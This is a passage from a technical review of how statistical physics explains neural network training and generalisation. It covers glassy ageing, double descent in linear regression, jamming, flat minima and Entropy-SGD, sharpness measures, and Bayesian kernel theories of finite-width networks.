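A more direct way to look for glassy behaviour is to compare how networks and glasses change over time. When a glass cools suddenly, it does not settle into equilibrium but keeps changing, more and more slowly. Baity-Jesi and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Dynamics*, noted that training resembles such a sudden cooling, because it starts from random weights and then drives the loss down. They measured how far the weights move between a time t_w after the start and a later time t_w + t:

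Δ = (1/M) Σ (w_i(t_w) − w_i(t_w + t))²

where the sum runs over all M weights. In equilibrium, Δ depends only on the elapsed time t. In a glass it also depends on t_w, because an older glass takes longer to move the same distance. Physicists call this ageing.

Their reference was the spherical spin glass with three-spin interactions, which Choromanska's argument gives when H = 3. After sudden cooling, its energy falls slowly and levels off at the highest and widest minima, well above the lowest ones. The system sits at the edges of valleys, and its descent slows because fewer and fewer directions lead downwards and more and more are nearly flat, not because barriers block it.

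The networks ranged from a small convolutional network with about 60,000 weights to an 18-layer residual network. Baity-Jesi and colleagues trained them on standard image sets, mostly until long after the networks had fitted every training example. Training went through three stages. At first the loss hardly changed. Then it fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of time, and the weights aged as in a glass. Once the loss approached zero, the ageing stopped, but the weights kept drifting along the bottom of the landscape at a rate that no longer depended on how long training had lasted.

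Over-parameterised networks differ from the spin glass in the last stage. A three-spin glass with as many variables as these networks have weights would need an exponentially long time to get below its highest minima, but the networks reached a loss close to zero in ordinary training. An under-parameterised network showed typical glassy behaviour. Its displacement curves show ageing like that of physical glasses, according to the lecture notes *High-Dimensional Non-Convex Landscapes and Gradient Descent Dynamics* (2023). This fits the older result that a spin-glass phase can be the equilibrium state when the student cannot represent the rule, since in both cases no weight setting satisfies every example.

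The evidence comes from a few architectures, and a displacement curve describes one training run, not the population of solutions. But it weakens the idea that high barriers separate the solutions of over-parameterised networks, as Martin and Mahoney pictured for the memorising phase. Huang and Deng also describe a proof by Quynh Nguyen that, in sufficiently over-parameterised networks with piecewise-linear units such as ReLUs, all the weight settings below any given loss form one connected region, so no barrier separates one interpolating solution from another.

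### The peak in test error

The interpolation threshold, where fitting the training data exactly becomes possible, separates under-parameterised networks from over-parameterised ones. In the 1990s, Manfred Opper and other physicists calculated that the test error of simple networks can peak sharply there. By 2019 researchers had seen the same peak in deep networks. As the number of weights grows, the test error falls, rises to a peak near the threshold, then falls again. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues called this curve double descent.

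Linear regression is the simplest model with such a peak, and its test error has an exact formula. A linear teacher labels P inputs, each a vector of N standard normal numbers, and adds noise of variance D to every label. A linear student with N weights minimises the squared error. Let r = N/P be the number of parameters per example, the inverse of the load.

When r is less than 1, the student's weights equal the teacher's plus an error caused by the noise. The examples determine some directions in weight space better than others. If the squared components of the P inputs along a direction add up to λ, the noise gives the student's weight in that direction an error of variance D/λ. The extra test error is the sum of D/λ over all N directions. For normal inputs the sum has an average of D·N/(P − N − 1), which for large networks gives

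D · r/(1 − r)

When r is greater than 1, infinitely many students fit the data, and gradient descent from zero finds the shortest. Its weights vary only in the P directions that the examples span, and the same sum over these P directions gives

D · 1/(r − 1)

The noise term is therefore 9 times the noise variance at r = 0.9, infinite at r = 1, 10 times the variance at r = 1.1 and equal to it at r = 2. With 1,000 examples and 900 weights, the smallest λ is about 2.6, compared with an average of 1,000. The examples barely constrain the direction with the smallest λ, so the student fits noise along it with very large weights, which make its predictions on new inputs much less accurate. When there are more weights than examples, even the least constrained of the spanned directions becomes better determined as N grows, so the noise adds less error.

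The noise term is only part of the test error. Above the threshold, the student also misses the part of the teacher that lies outside the span of its examples. Li and Goldenfeld (2026) derived the full error in *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation–Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization* and confirmed it with simulations. The table uses their formula for a student that starts from zero, with the noise and the teacher's outputs each having variance 1. The total includes the noise in the new label.

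| Parameters per example r | Noise term | Missing part of the teacher | Total test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 10 | 0.09 | 11.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.9 | 2.01 |

A student that always output zero would have a test error of 2. In this example, the over-parameterised student never has a lower error than that, and the smallest students have the lowest error. Linear regression on unstructured inputs therefore explains the peak in test error and the fall beyond it, but not why very large networks outperform small ones on real data. It also lacks the first fall in test error, because the student always has the same form as the teacher, so extra flexibility never helps.

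Li and Goldenfeld show that a small penalty λ on the squared weights keeps the peak finite, with a height proportional to 1/√λ. Near the threshold, training takes a time proportional to 1/(1 − r)² to converge, or 25 times as long at r = 0.9 as at r = 0.5. Exactly at the threshold, the test error keeps growing as the square root of the training time. Stopping early therefore limits the test error near the peak, a calculable counterpart to Martin and Mahoney's qualitative claim about early stopping.

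### Jamming and the memory of the starting point

Physicists recognised the interpolation threshold as a kind of jamming. Grains added to a box can at first all fit without overlapping, but at a critical density they no longer can, and the pile becomes rigid. In a network, each training example corresponds to a pair of grains, and classifying it correctly with some margin corresponds to the pair not overlapping. The hinge loss, which is zero for every example beyond its margin and grows with the size of any violation, corresponds to a force that acts only between overlapping grains.

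Silvio Franz and Giorgio Parisi worked out this analogy for the perceptron in 2016. Gabrié and colleagues describe how Mario Geiger and colleagues extended it in 2019 to deep networks trained with the hinge loss. Under-parameterised networks have many isolated minima with error above zero. Adding parameters takes a network through the jamming transition, beyond which it is over-parameterised and has a large set of weight settings with zero error. This agrees with the results of Baity-Jesi and colleagues, who saw glassy behaviour only in under-parameterised networks.

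The ratio of weights to examples at which jamming occurs varies between problems. Linear regression with noisy labels jams at one weight per example. A spherical perceptron can fit two random labels per weight, so it jams at half a weight per example, but it never jams if another spherical perceptron generates the labels. The position of the test-error peak therefore depends on the architecture, the loss and the labels as well as the number of weights.

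Li and Goldenfeld described the same threshold through the dynamics of training, by studying how the weights respond to a small push partway through. Below the threshold, the effect of the push dies away. Above it, a fraction 1 − 1/r of the push remains permanently, which is half at r = 2 and 90% at r = 10. The weights also always depend on their starting values. Physicists call such a system non-ergodic, because it explores only part of the space open to it. The fluctuation-dissipation theorem, which in equilibrium links a system's response to a push with the size of its spontaneous fluctuations, no longer holds.

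Li and Goldenfeld compare this persistent memory to the current in a superconductor, which keeps flowing without a voltage, and they attribute the good generalisation of large networks to the broken ergodicity. More simply, the fraction 1 − 1/r equals (N − P)/N, the share of directions in weight space that no example constrains. Training leaves the components of the weights along these directions at their initial values. All the solutions lie in a single flat region without barriers, whereas in a spin glass ergodicity breaks because barriers separate many valleys.

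The memory of the initial weights limits the student's response to noise but adds an error of its own. In the formula for the test error above the threshold, this added error is (1 − 1/r) times the sum of the teacher's variance and the variance of the initial weights, so it is larger when training starts from larger random weights. In the example above with r = 2, starting from random weights as large as the teacher's raises the test error from 2.5 to 3.

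Whether training finds typical solutions can also be determined exactly for linear regression. If the initial weights are drawn independently from normal distributions with equal variance, gradient descent reaches a solution distributed exactly like a random draw from the initial distribution restricted to weights that fit the training labels. Training therefore returns a typical solution under this measure. Gradient descent started from zero weights reaches the average of these solutions, which has a lower test error than nearly all of them, as the centre of the solutions did for the spherical perceptron.

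## 2016 to 2025: flat minima and their link to test error

In linear regression all the solutions lie in one flat region, but the loss of a deep network has valleys of many shapes. Training might favour the wide, flat ones, where the weights can move a long way without raising the loss much. These are the continuous-weight counterpart of the dense clusters of solutions that algorithms find in binary perceptrons.

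Training ends at points where the loss is flat in most directions. The eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, give the curvature along different directions. Chaudhari, Choromanska and colleagues (2016), in *Entropy-SGD*, computed all of them for a network with 47,658 weights trained on handwritten digits. About 94% were smaller than 0.0001 in size, while the largest was almost 40. This flatness alone is weak evidence about test error, because a linear model with ten times as many weights as examples has no curvature in 90% of its directions, however badly it generalises.

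### Local entropy as a smoothed loss

Chaudhari and colleagues, who included several of the physicists behind the work on binary perceptrons, wanted a training method that seeks wide valleys on purpose. They replaced the training loss L(w) with the negative of a local entropy:

F(w, γ) = ln ∫ exp(−L(w′) − (γ/2) ‖w − w′‖²) dw′

The integral runs over all weight settings w′, and the exponential is largest for those that have a low loss and lie close to w. In the binary perceptron, a neighbour counted only if it fitted every example and lay at a chosen distance. Here every setting counts to some degree, and the parameter γ, called the scope, controls how quickly its contribution fades with distance. When γ is very large, only the immediate surroundings matter and −F follows the original loss. When γ is very small, F is almost the same everywhere.

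Near the bottom of a valley, the loss is roughly a parabola in each direction. If the valley floor has loss L₀ and the curvature along direction i is λᵢ, the local entropy at the bottom is

F = −L₀ − ½ Σ ln(γ + λᵢ) + constant

A wide valley can therefore have higher local entropy than a sharp one with a lower floor. Suppose a network with one weight has two valleys far apart, a sharp one with curvature 100 and floor 0, and a wide one with curvature 1 and floor 1. The wide valley's local entropy is higher by 1.26 at γ = 0.1, the two are equal at γ ≈ 14.5, and the sharp valley's is higher by 0.66 at γ = 100. With many weights, each direction adds a term, so small differences in curvature can together outweigh a large difference in loss.

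### Entropy-SGD and replicated training

To increase F, an algorithm needs its slope. The gradient of −F is γ(w − ⟨w′⟩), where ⟨w′⟩ is the average position of w′ when each setting has a probability proportional to the exponential in the integral. The weights therefore move towards the centre of the low-loss region around them. Entropy-SGD estimates this centre with a short inner loop before each update:

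1. Make a copy w′ of the current weights w.
2. Train the copy for 5 to 20 steps of SGD, adding to each step a pull back towards w and a little random noise.
3. Keep a running average of the copy's positions that gives later steps more weight.
4. Move w towards this average, then start again with a new copy.

The noise makes the copy sample the neighbourhood approximately from the Gibbs distribution. The scope γ grows exponentially during training, so the algorithm first searches for large regions and then settles into the lowest part of one.

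In the parabolic valley, the slope of −F is the distance from the bottom times γλ/(γ + λ), instead of the distance times λ. At γ = 1, a curvature of 100 acts like one of 0.99 and a curvature of 1 like one of 0.5, so at the same distance the sharper valley's slope is about twice the flatter one's, instead of 100 times.

In the 2016 experiments, Entropy-SGD mostly performed about as well as SGD. On CIFAR-10 it misclassified 7.81% of the test images, against 7.71% for SGD. On handwritten digits its error rate was 0.50% against 0.51% for one network and 1.37% against 1.39% for another. Entropy-SGD did better at predicting the next word in a text, reaching a perplexity (a measure of prediction error; lower is better) of 77.7 after 25 passes through the data, against 78.6 after 55 for SGD. Chaudhari and colleagues also derived a bound implying that Entropy-SGD should generalise better than SGD.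 The proof assumes that no eigenvalue of the Hessian is close to zero, which they admitted is unrealistic, since most of the eigenvalues they measured were close to zero.

Training several coupled copies of the network, the method that had worked for binary weights, avoids the inner loop. Pittorino, Lucibello and colleagues (2021), in *Entropic Gradient Descent Algorithms and Wide Flat Minima*, applied it to deep networks. The derivation from local entropy, which Baldassi and colleagues published in 2016, gives each setting w a probability proportional to exp(yF), with y a whole number. Since exp(F) is an integral over one copy w′, exp(yF) is an integral over y copies, each tied to w by a spring of strength γ. The setting w now appears only in the springs, and integrating over it leaves the y copies with a joint loss

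Σ L(wᵃ) + (γ/2) Σ ‖wᵃ − w̄‖²

where w̄ is their average. Minimising this loss with SGD pushes the copies together into a region that has room for all of them. In practice Pittorino and colleagues used three copies and increased γ by a factor of 10,000 during training, by which time the copies had collapsed onto a single network.

The table gives their historical test errors in per cent, for networks that are small by current standards. In the first three columns of results, each method made the same total number of passes through the data. In the last column, each of the three copies made as many passes as the single network trained by SGD.

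| Data and network | SGD | Entropy-SGD | Three copies | Three copies, triple computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 13.1 | 12.1 | 12.4 | 11.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 6.4 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.3 |
| CIFAR-100, EfficientNet-B0 | 20.5 | 20.1 | 20.6 | 19.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 45.2 | 41.7 | 41.5 | 39.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet, DenseNet-121 | 41.4 | 38.6 | 39.8 | 38.9 |

The gains at equal computation range from zero to about four percentage points and are largest where the baseline is weakest. Pittorino and colleagues did not tune the baselines to the best achievable error, so some of the gain might disappear against stronger baselines.

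They also checked whether these methods find flatter regions. Belief propagation can estimate local entropy only in small networks, such as one with nine hidden units that they trained on 500 images of clothing. For deep networks they used local energy, the average rise in training error when random noise changes each weight by a given percentage. The two measures could disagree, because local entropy depends on the size of a region's lowest parts and local energy on the region's average height. In the small network, the algorithms ranked in the same order on both measures and on test error.

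Sharpness-aware minimisation, which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2021, lowers the highest loss within a small distance ρ of the current weights. It takes one step uphill to estimate where that highest loss lies, then updates the original weights using the gradient there. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) classifies Entropy-SGD as a method based on random perturbations and sharpness-aware minimisation as one based on the worst perturbation. At a minimum, the worst perturbation raises the loss by about ½ρ²λ, where λ is the largest curvature. Sharpness-aware minimisation therefore responds only to the direction of largest curvature, whereas local entropy adds up a contribution from every direction.

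### A second threshold in over-parameterised networks

The binary perceptron is a poor model of over-parameterisation because it has exactly one weight per input number, so adding weights also changes the problem it has to learn. *Learning through atypical "phase transitions" in overparameterized neural networks* (Baldassi, Lauditi and colleagues, 2022) separates the size of the network from the difficulty of the problem. A teacher with D binary weights labels P inputs, each made of D normally distributed numbers. A fixed random layer turns each input into N numbers, each the sign of a random weighted sum, and the student trains N binary weights on these N numbers. N can then grow while the teacher and the examples stay the same.

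Solutions exist only when the load P/N, the number of training examples divided by the number of student weights, is below the interpolation threshold. With two examples per teacher weight, this threshold is about 1.045. But efficient algorithms appear to succeed only below a load of about 0.906, which Baldassi and colleagues call the local-entropy transition. For 10,000 examples and a teacher with 5,000 weights, solutions first appear when the student has about 9,570 weights, but efficient algorithms appear to find them only from about 11,040.

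To locate the second threshold, Baldassi and colleagues drew a solution uniformly from those with at least a given margin and calculated how many other solutions lie at each distance from it. Solutions drawn without a margin requirement are isolated at every load, even when the weights far outnumber the examples, but solutions with a high margin have many neighbours. Changing a random 1% of the binary weights shifts each example's score by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 0.2. The largest possible margin is 0.847 at a load of 0.5 with eight examples per teacher weight. This is more than four standard deviations, so nearly every such change leaves a typical example on the correct side.

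At low loads, the number of solutions around a maximum-margin solution rises steadily with distance, so the solution belongs to a region that extends across much of weight space. Above a transition load, the number dips at short distances, which indicates small, separate clusters. The calculation suggests that new solutions fill the gaps between clusters as the network grows, until they join. The resulting large region still contains only an exponentially small fraction of all solutions when each is counted equally. Baldassi and colleagues note that their criterion probably slightly underestimates the transition load.

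None of the four algorithms tested on problems with 603 examples found a solution above the transition. Below it, simulated annealing found solutions with the test error that the theory predicts for typical solutions, while two message-passing methods and a version of SGD for binary weights reached much lower test errors. Simulated annealing succeeded only because the problems were small, and it stopped finding solutions when the networks grew at fixed load.

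Experiments on more realistic networks covered three cases. The first was a two-layer network with continuous weights and nine hidden units, trained on 10,005 examples from a random teacher. SGD and a message-passing method both failed to train it below about 0.36 weights per example. The second was a network with five hidden layers that classified digits as odd or even, and the third was a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. In all three cases, at the smallest network size where training succeeded, the solutions from different runs were far apart and small changes to the weights hardly raised the training error. As the networks grew, the solutions became flatter and their test errors fell.

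Baldassi and colleagues took the distance between solutions as a sign that the networks had already passed the interpolation threshold. In a convex problem the last solutions converge to a point, but in the binary perceptron they are still far apart when they disappear. The tests therefore rule out the convex picture for these networks, but they do not establish a range of sizes with solutions that training cannot find. Even for the solvable model, Zecchina and Perrupato describe the difficulty of finding solutions between the two thresholds as a conjecture.

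### The same function with different sharpness

In 2017, Dinh and colleagues objected that flatness depends on how the network is parameterised. Multiplying every weight that enters a ReLU unit by 10 and dividing every weight that leaves it by 10 does not change the output for any input, but it can change the curvature of the loss. For example, a network with one weight in each of two layers can have the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)², whose largest curvature at any minimum is 2(w₁² + w₂²). This is 4 at w₁ = w₂ = 1 and about 200 at w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1, although the function and its test error are the same. Local entropy, as Chaudhari and colleagues define it, also changes because it depends on the curvatures.

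Adaptive sharpness measures avoid this objection by scaling the perturbation of each weight to that weight's size, as in the local energy. Changing both weights by 1% changes their product by about 2% at either minimum. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested whether these measures predict test error among networks with the same architecture and training set. They used a rank correlation that is 1 if the sharper of two networks always has the higher test error, 0 if it does half the time, and −1 if it never does.

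- In 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation was near zero or negative.
- In 72 versions of CLIP, an image model pretrained on a much larger data set, sharpness did not identify the networks with the lowest error on ImageNet. On altered or unusual images the flatter networks did worse.
- In 50 copies of the language model BERT that differed only in the random seed of their final training, errors on one test of unusual sentences ranged from 45% to 95%. The correlation with sharpness never exceeded 0.04.

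Many of these networks had not reached zero training error, so they were not interpolating solutions. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also trained 200 residual networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with at most 1% training error. Among residual networks trained with the same data augmentation, sharper ones had higher test errors. Across all the residual networks, the correlation between sharpness and test error was weak, at 0.30 in one comparison and −0.36 in another. For the transformers it was −0.68 with one measure, so the flatter of two networks had the higher test error in 84% of pairs.

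Sharpness mostly varied with the learning rate, and higher rates led to flatter solutions. A high learning rate helps when training a residual network from scratch but can destroy useful features when adapting a pretrained one.

A solvable example shows why no single measure can work for all data. In a linear model whose coefficients are products of two weights, βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ, one version of average sharpness equals the sum of the absolute coefficients, and the corresponding worst-case sharpness equals the largest absolute coefficient. A low sum suits a teacher that depends on a few inputs, while a low maximum suits one that depends on all inputs about equally. One solution can be flatter than another by the first measure and sharper by the second, and which measure predicts test error depends on the teacher.

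In the spherical perceptron with a teacher, adding training examples shrinks the region of solutions but lowers the typical test error, so flatness is at most a way to rank solutions to the same training set.

### The physicists' reply

Pittorino, Ferraro and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Networks on Toroids*, answered the rescaling objection by removing the redundancy. They rescaled the weights entering each hidden unit to length 1 and moved the factor to the next layer, so each hidden unit corresponds to a point on a sphere and networks that differ only by rescaling coincide. Swapping hidden units also leaves the output unchanged, so before measuring the distance between two networks, they reordered the units of one to match the other as closely as possible.

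One study compared solutions from replicated training, ordinary SGD and a method that starts from a deliberately bad point to produce over-fitting. Across three architectures and three image sets, replicated training gave the flattest solutions with the lowest test errors, and the over-fitted solutions were the sharpest. Flatter solutions were also closer together and had lower barriers between them. For a large convolutional network on CIFAR-10, training error still reached about 20% on the straight path between two of the flattest solutions, but it stayed below 0.1% on a path with a single bend.

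These experiments measured flatness by local energy, not local entropy. Local energy uses noise proportional to the weights, so rescaling a hidden unit does not change it. Removing the symmetries therefore matters for the distances and barriers but adds little to the evidence that flatness predicts test error. Local entropy with fixed weight lengths has been feasible to compute only for small networks, such as the one with nine hidden units.

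Pittorino and colleagues compared solutions chosen to differ greatly, including some deliberately over-fitted ones, whereas Andriushchenko and colleagues compared networks from ordinary training recipes. Both results can hold if flatness separates badly over-fitted solutions from ordinary ones but does not reliably rank the ordinary ones. Flatness is also an imperfect guide to test error in the binary perceptron, where the teacher has no test error yet is as isolated as a typical solution.

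### Barriers made of curvature

Training stays near one solution even when low-loss paths connect it to others. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, attribute this to changes in curvature along the paths.

Their toy model is a particle with energy ½g(y)x² and random noise at temperature T. The valley floor, x = 0, has zero energy for every y, so there is no barrier along it. But x fluctuates with variance T/g(y), so the particle has less room where g(y) is large. Integrating over x gives a probability of position y proportional to 1/√g(y), as if the particle had an extra energy of ½T ln g(y). The paper prints T ln g(y), which is twice what the integral gives. Half the logarithm of the curvature also appears in the formula for local entropy.

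The effect multiplies across steep directions. If the curvature doubles in 1,000 directions, the probability falls by a factor of 2^500, or about 10^150, so the particle almost never crosses such a region, even though the loss stays the same.

To look for this effect, Di Carlo and colleagues trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 from different starting points and joined pairs of them by low-loss paths. The loss along the paths was often lower than at the ends, while the curvature rose steeply towards the middle. They then placed a network partway along a path and trained it with SGD, returning it to the path after every 15 steps. It drifted back to the nearer end, even when the loss was higher there. The drift was faster with smaller batches and larger learning rates, as expected if SGD noise causes it.

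Di Carlo and colleagues also tested when the barriers form. They trained pairs of networks together for some time, then continued training each network with the data in a different order. The longer the shared training, the lower the loss barrier on the straight line between the final networks. The rise in curvature remained even when the loss barrier had almost disappeared.

Dinh's objection does not apply to this use of curvature, because SGD takes its steps in the raw weights. The raw curvature therefore governs its motion, even though rescaling the network would change that curvature. A different weakness is that the experiments cover only straight lines and the paths that one search method finds, although very many low-loss paths connect two solutions.

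Di Carlo and colleagues suggest that such barriers could also keep SGD away from over-fitted solutions, which would explain why long training at near-zero loss often does little harm. Their experiments connected solutions from ordinary training, so they do not test this idea. Testing it would require measuring curvature and test error along paths from ordinary solutions to over-fitted ones.

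## 2018 to 2026: extending the calculation to deep networks

A typical spherical perceptron does little better than guessing when it has far fewer examples than weights, yet deep networks generalise well in that regime. One reason may be that, in a network with hidden layers, a great many weight settings compute nearly the same function, and some functions have vastly more of these settings than others. Every direction of a perceptron's weight vector, by contrast, gives a different classifier. From about 2018, researchers worked out how weight space divides among functions, first for infinitely wide networks and then for networks of finite width.

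These calculations use a Gibbs distribution with a Bayesian prior, which gives each weight an independent normal distribution around zero. The loss is usually the squared error, and the test error is the average squared error on new examples, not the share of wrong answers.

### Infinitely wide networks

Consider a network with one hidden layer of N units. Unit i receives a weighted sum h_i(x) of the numbers in the input x and passes on σ(h_i(x)), where σ is a fixed nonlinear function. The output is

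f(x) = (1/√N) Σ a_i σ(h_i(x))

where the a_i are the output weights. If all the weights are random and independent, f(x) is a sum of N independent terms, so for large N it has a normal distribution. The same holds jointly for the outputs on any fixed set of inputs. Their covariance K(x, x′), known as the kernel, is the average of σ(h(x))σ(h(x′)) over the random weights of a single unit.

The kernel K measures how similarly random networks respond to two inputs. If σ is the error function, an S-shaped curve, and the entries of each input have a mean square of 1, then K = (2/π) arcsin(2c/3), where c is the overlap of the two inputs. Inputs with an overlap of 0.9 give outputs with a correlation of 0.88, and inputs with no overlap give uncorrelated outputs. Each further layer applies the same rule to the kernel of the layer below.

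In *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning*, Ringel, Rubin and colleagues (2025) trace this result to Radford Neal's 1996 work. Later researchers extended it to convolutional networks with many channels and to transformers with many attention heads, which work in parallel within each layer.

### Entropy as a cost on functions

The training loss depends on the weights only through the network's outputs. One can therefore add up the probability of all the weight settings that give the same outputs f. At infinite width, the result is

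P(f) ∝ exp( −(1/2T) Σ (f_μ − y_μ)² − ½ f K⁻¹ f )

The sum runs over the training examples, whose labels are y_μ. The vector f lists the outputs on the training inputs and on any test inputs of interest, and K is the matrix of kernel values between all these inputs. The weights no longer appear in the formula. The actual training images enter through K, so the theory doesn't need to assume that the inputs are random, as Gardner's calculation does.

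The first term in the exponent is the energy divided by the temperature. To interpret the second, Ringel and colleagues replace the normal prior with a uniform distribution of the same variance, which gives the same kernel at infinite width. All weight settings within a box are then equally likely, and the prior probability of f is the fraction of the box whose weights produce the outputs f. The second term, f K⁻¹ f / 2, is therefore minus the logarithm of the volume of those weights, up to a constant. This logarithm is the entropy of the function. As T approaches zero, only interpolating solutions remain, and entropy determines their outputs on new inputs.

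This effect can be strong for two similar images. Suppose that K is 1 for each image with itself and 0.98 between the two. The matrix K then has an eigenvalue of 1.98 for the direction in which both outputs move together, and 0.02 for the direction in which they move oppositely. The penalty in log weight volume is ½ × 2/1.98, or about 0.5, for a function that outputs +1 on both images, and ½ × 2/0.02, or 50, for a function that outputs +1 on one and −1 on the other. The second function's weight volume is therefore smaller by a factor of exp(49.5), about 3 × 10^21.

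When the network is trained at zero temperature on the first image alone, with the label +1, the solutions give the second image a mean output of about 0.98, with a standard deviation of 0.2. An output of −1 is about ten standard deviations from the mean, although some weight settings produce it.

Ringel and colleagues conclude that highly over-fitted solutions, which match the training data but behave erratically elsewhere, occupy very little of weight space and are therefore hard to find by training. This is one of the clearest statements of the view that over-fitting is atypical, but the conclusion depends on several assumptions.

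The most important assumption is that the true rule is simple according to the kernel. Entropy favours functions that are simple in this sense, whether or not they are correct. For example, if the correct labels of the two images are +1 and −1, nearly every solution for the first image misclassifies the second. To connect simplicity with good performance, Ringel and colleagues rely on experiments in which regression with these kernels works well on real data.

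The eigenvalues must also differ widely in size. If they are all about equal, entropy penalises all functions of a given size equally. Ringel and colleagues note that artificial kernels with nearly equal eigenvalues over-fit near the interpolation threshold.

The prior matters too, because it keeps the weights small, with a typical size proportional to 1/√N. Ringel and colleagues argue that the geometry of weight space is still needed to explain why the network does not over-fit, because weights of this size can produce very large outputs, of order √N, if they act together. Such wild functions are possible under the prior but rare.

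### Which functions a network finds cheap

The eigenvalues of K depend on the architecture. They add up to the average of K(x, x), which stays fixed, so an eigenvalue shared by many functions must be small. If the inputs of a fully connected network are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, about d^q independent polynomials of degree q share an eigenvalue. That eigenvalue is at most of order d^(−q), and the network needs on the order of d^q examples before it starts to learn polynomials of that degree.

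Learning a cubic feature of a CIFAR-10 image, which consists of 3,072 numbers, would take about 3,072³, or 29 billion, examples. A convolutional network that processes separate patches of 27 numbers needs only about 27³, or 20,000, examples to learn a cubic feature of a patch. An interpolating solution that is typical for one architecture can therefore be extremely rare for another trained on the same images.

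The kernel also predicts a learning curve. Suppose that the target function has a component y_k along the eigenfunction with eigenvalue λ_k. When the average loss is much smaller than T, the average trained network reproduces this component multiplied by

λ_k / (λ_k + T/P)

With T = 0.1 and P = 1,000, the network recovers 99% of a component with λ = 0.01 and 1% of one with λ = 0.000001. With more examples, it learns components with smaller eigenvalues. At zero temperature, the components that the network has not yet learned act like additional noise. If the eigenvalues and the squared components of the target both fall as k^(−1−a), the number of learned components grows in proportion to P and the test error falls as P^(−a). Unlike the binary perceptron, such a network improves smoothly as P grows, at a rate determined by the data.

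### What infinite width leaves out

During training, the hidden layers of a real network come to represent the features that matter for the task, a process called feature learning. Ringel and colleagues cite transfer learning as evidence, since layers trained on one task are useful for another. Infinite width rules out any useful form of feature learning, because the kernel is an average over infinitely many hidden units and a fixed number of examples cannot move it from its expected value. Each layer therefore acts on the next in the same way whatever the training data.

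Ringel and colleagues report that convolutional networks of finite width outperform their infinite-width versions by around 5%. They also calculated the first corrections for finite width and found that these grow with the number of examples, so the infinite-width limit is accurate only when the number of examples P is much smaller than the width N. Typical networks have about 1,000 units or 100 channels in a layer and are usually trained on far more examples than that.

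One remedy keeps the width infinite but shrinks the network's initial outputs, so the hidden units must change to fit the labels. The kernel then adapts to the target, which can greatly reduce the number of examples needed when the initial kernel suits the task poorly (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026, *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*). The other remedy lets the number of examples and the width grow together.

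### One rescaling factor per layer

Li and Sompolinsky (2020), in *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks*, solved this second case for networks whose units output their weighted sums unchanged. Such a network can compute only linear functions of its input, but its weights multiply one another, so learning is still nonlinear in the weights. Li and Sompolinsky summed over the weights one layer at a time, starting from the output.

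The sum is manageable because of how the kernel fluctuates in a layer of finite width. With N units, the kernel is an average over N random contributions, and along any fixed direction it equals its expected value multiplied by a random factor q. The probability of a given q is roughly

exp( −N (q − 1 − ln q) / 2 )

At infinite width q is always 1. At N = 200, a value of ½ has a probability of about exp(−19).

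The training data can make such an unlikely value worthwhile. Pacelli, Ariosto and colleagues (2022), in *A statistical mechanics framework for Bayesian deep neural networks*, derived the corresponding theory for nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. Let α = P/N be the number of examples per hidden unit, and let s = y K⁻¹ y / P, which is twice the entropy cost of the training labels per example. At zero temperature their equations give

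q = ½ [ 1 − α + √((1 − α)² + 4αs) ]

If a random network had generated the labels, s would be about 1 and q would also be 1. Labels with a smaller s give a smaller q.

With P = 200 examples, N = 200 hidden units and s = 0.25, the formula gives q = ½. Networks with this factor are exp(19) times rarer under the prior than networks with q = 1, but a randomly chosen one is about exp(44) times as likely to fit the labels. Almost all solutions therefore come from a part of weight space that is exponentially rare before training. The first exponent grows with N and the second with P, so neither dominates when N and P grow together.

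Pacelli and colleagues split the test error of a solution drawn from the Gibbs distribution into the squared error of the average prediction and the variance of individual solutions around it. At zero temperature the factor q cancels out of the average prediction and multiplies the variance. A finite hidden layer therefore changes only the spread of typical solutions around the average prediction. The network generalises better than an infinitely wide one when s is below 1 and worse when s is above 1.

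Rescaling a kernel by one number is a weak form of feature learning, because the relative penalties on different functions stay the same. *Feature learning in finite-width Bayesian deep linear networks with multiple outputs* (2024) explains that a network with several outputs has a matrix of factors instead of a single number, and that a convolutional network has a separate factor for each local part of the kernel. These extra factors let the data change the kernel's shape.

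No exact calculation of this kind exists for deep nonlinear networks. Li and Sompolinsky proposed, without a derivation, using their equations with the kernel of ReLU units. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (Baglioni, Keup and colleagues, 2026) derives the same equations by assuming that the fluctuations of each layer's kernel, after passing through the layers above, still follow the law that holds exactly in linear networks. This leaves one factor per hidden layer, and only the product of these factors multiplies the infinite-width kernel.

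### Comparisons with sampled networks

Pacelli and colleagues tested their formula on networks with one hidden layer, using greyscale CIFAR-10 images and MNIST digits. They trained with Langevin dynamics, which follows the gradient of the loss on the whole training set and adds random noise at every step. If run for long enough, it samples weights from the Gibbs distribution. They averaged each measured test error over 450 weight settings, taken 10,000 steps apart. The formula predicted that test error would fall steadily with width when s was above 1 and rise steadily when s was below 1. It also predicted that a stronger penalty on the output weights would lower the error at any width and eventually make it independent of width. They checked these last two predictions with 3,000 CIFAR-10 examples and with 500 MNIST examples.

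In networks with several ReLU layers, adding layers shrinks the kernel towards zero, which pushes s above 1. In a test with 100 examples and 1,000 units per layer, finite networks could beat the infinite-width prediction only on MNIST with fewer than three hidden layers.

Baglioni and colleagues made the most extensive comparison of the theory with sampled networks, using up to about ten hidden layers and about 1,000 training examples. For MNIST, they used 200 units in every layer, a temperature of 0.1 and 1,000 test images, and they sampled the weights with two algorithms. Across depths and training-set sizes, the theory matched the measured test error with an R² of 0.999 and the training loss with an R² of 0.993, without any parameters fitted to the sampled networks.

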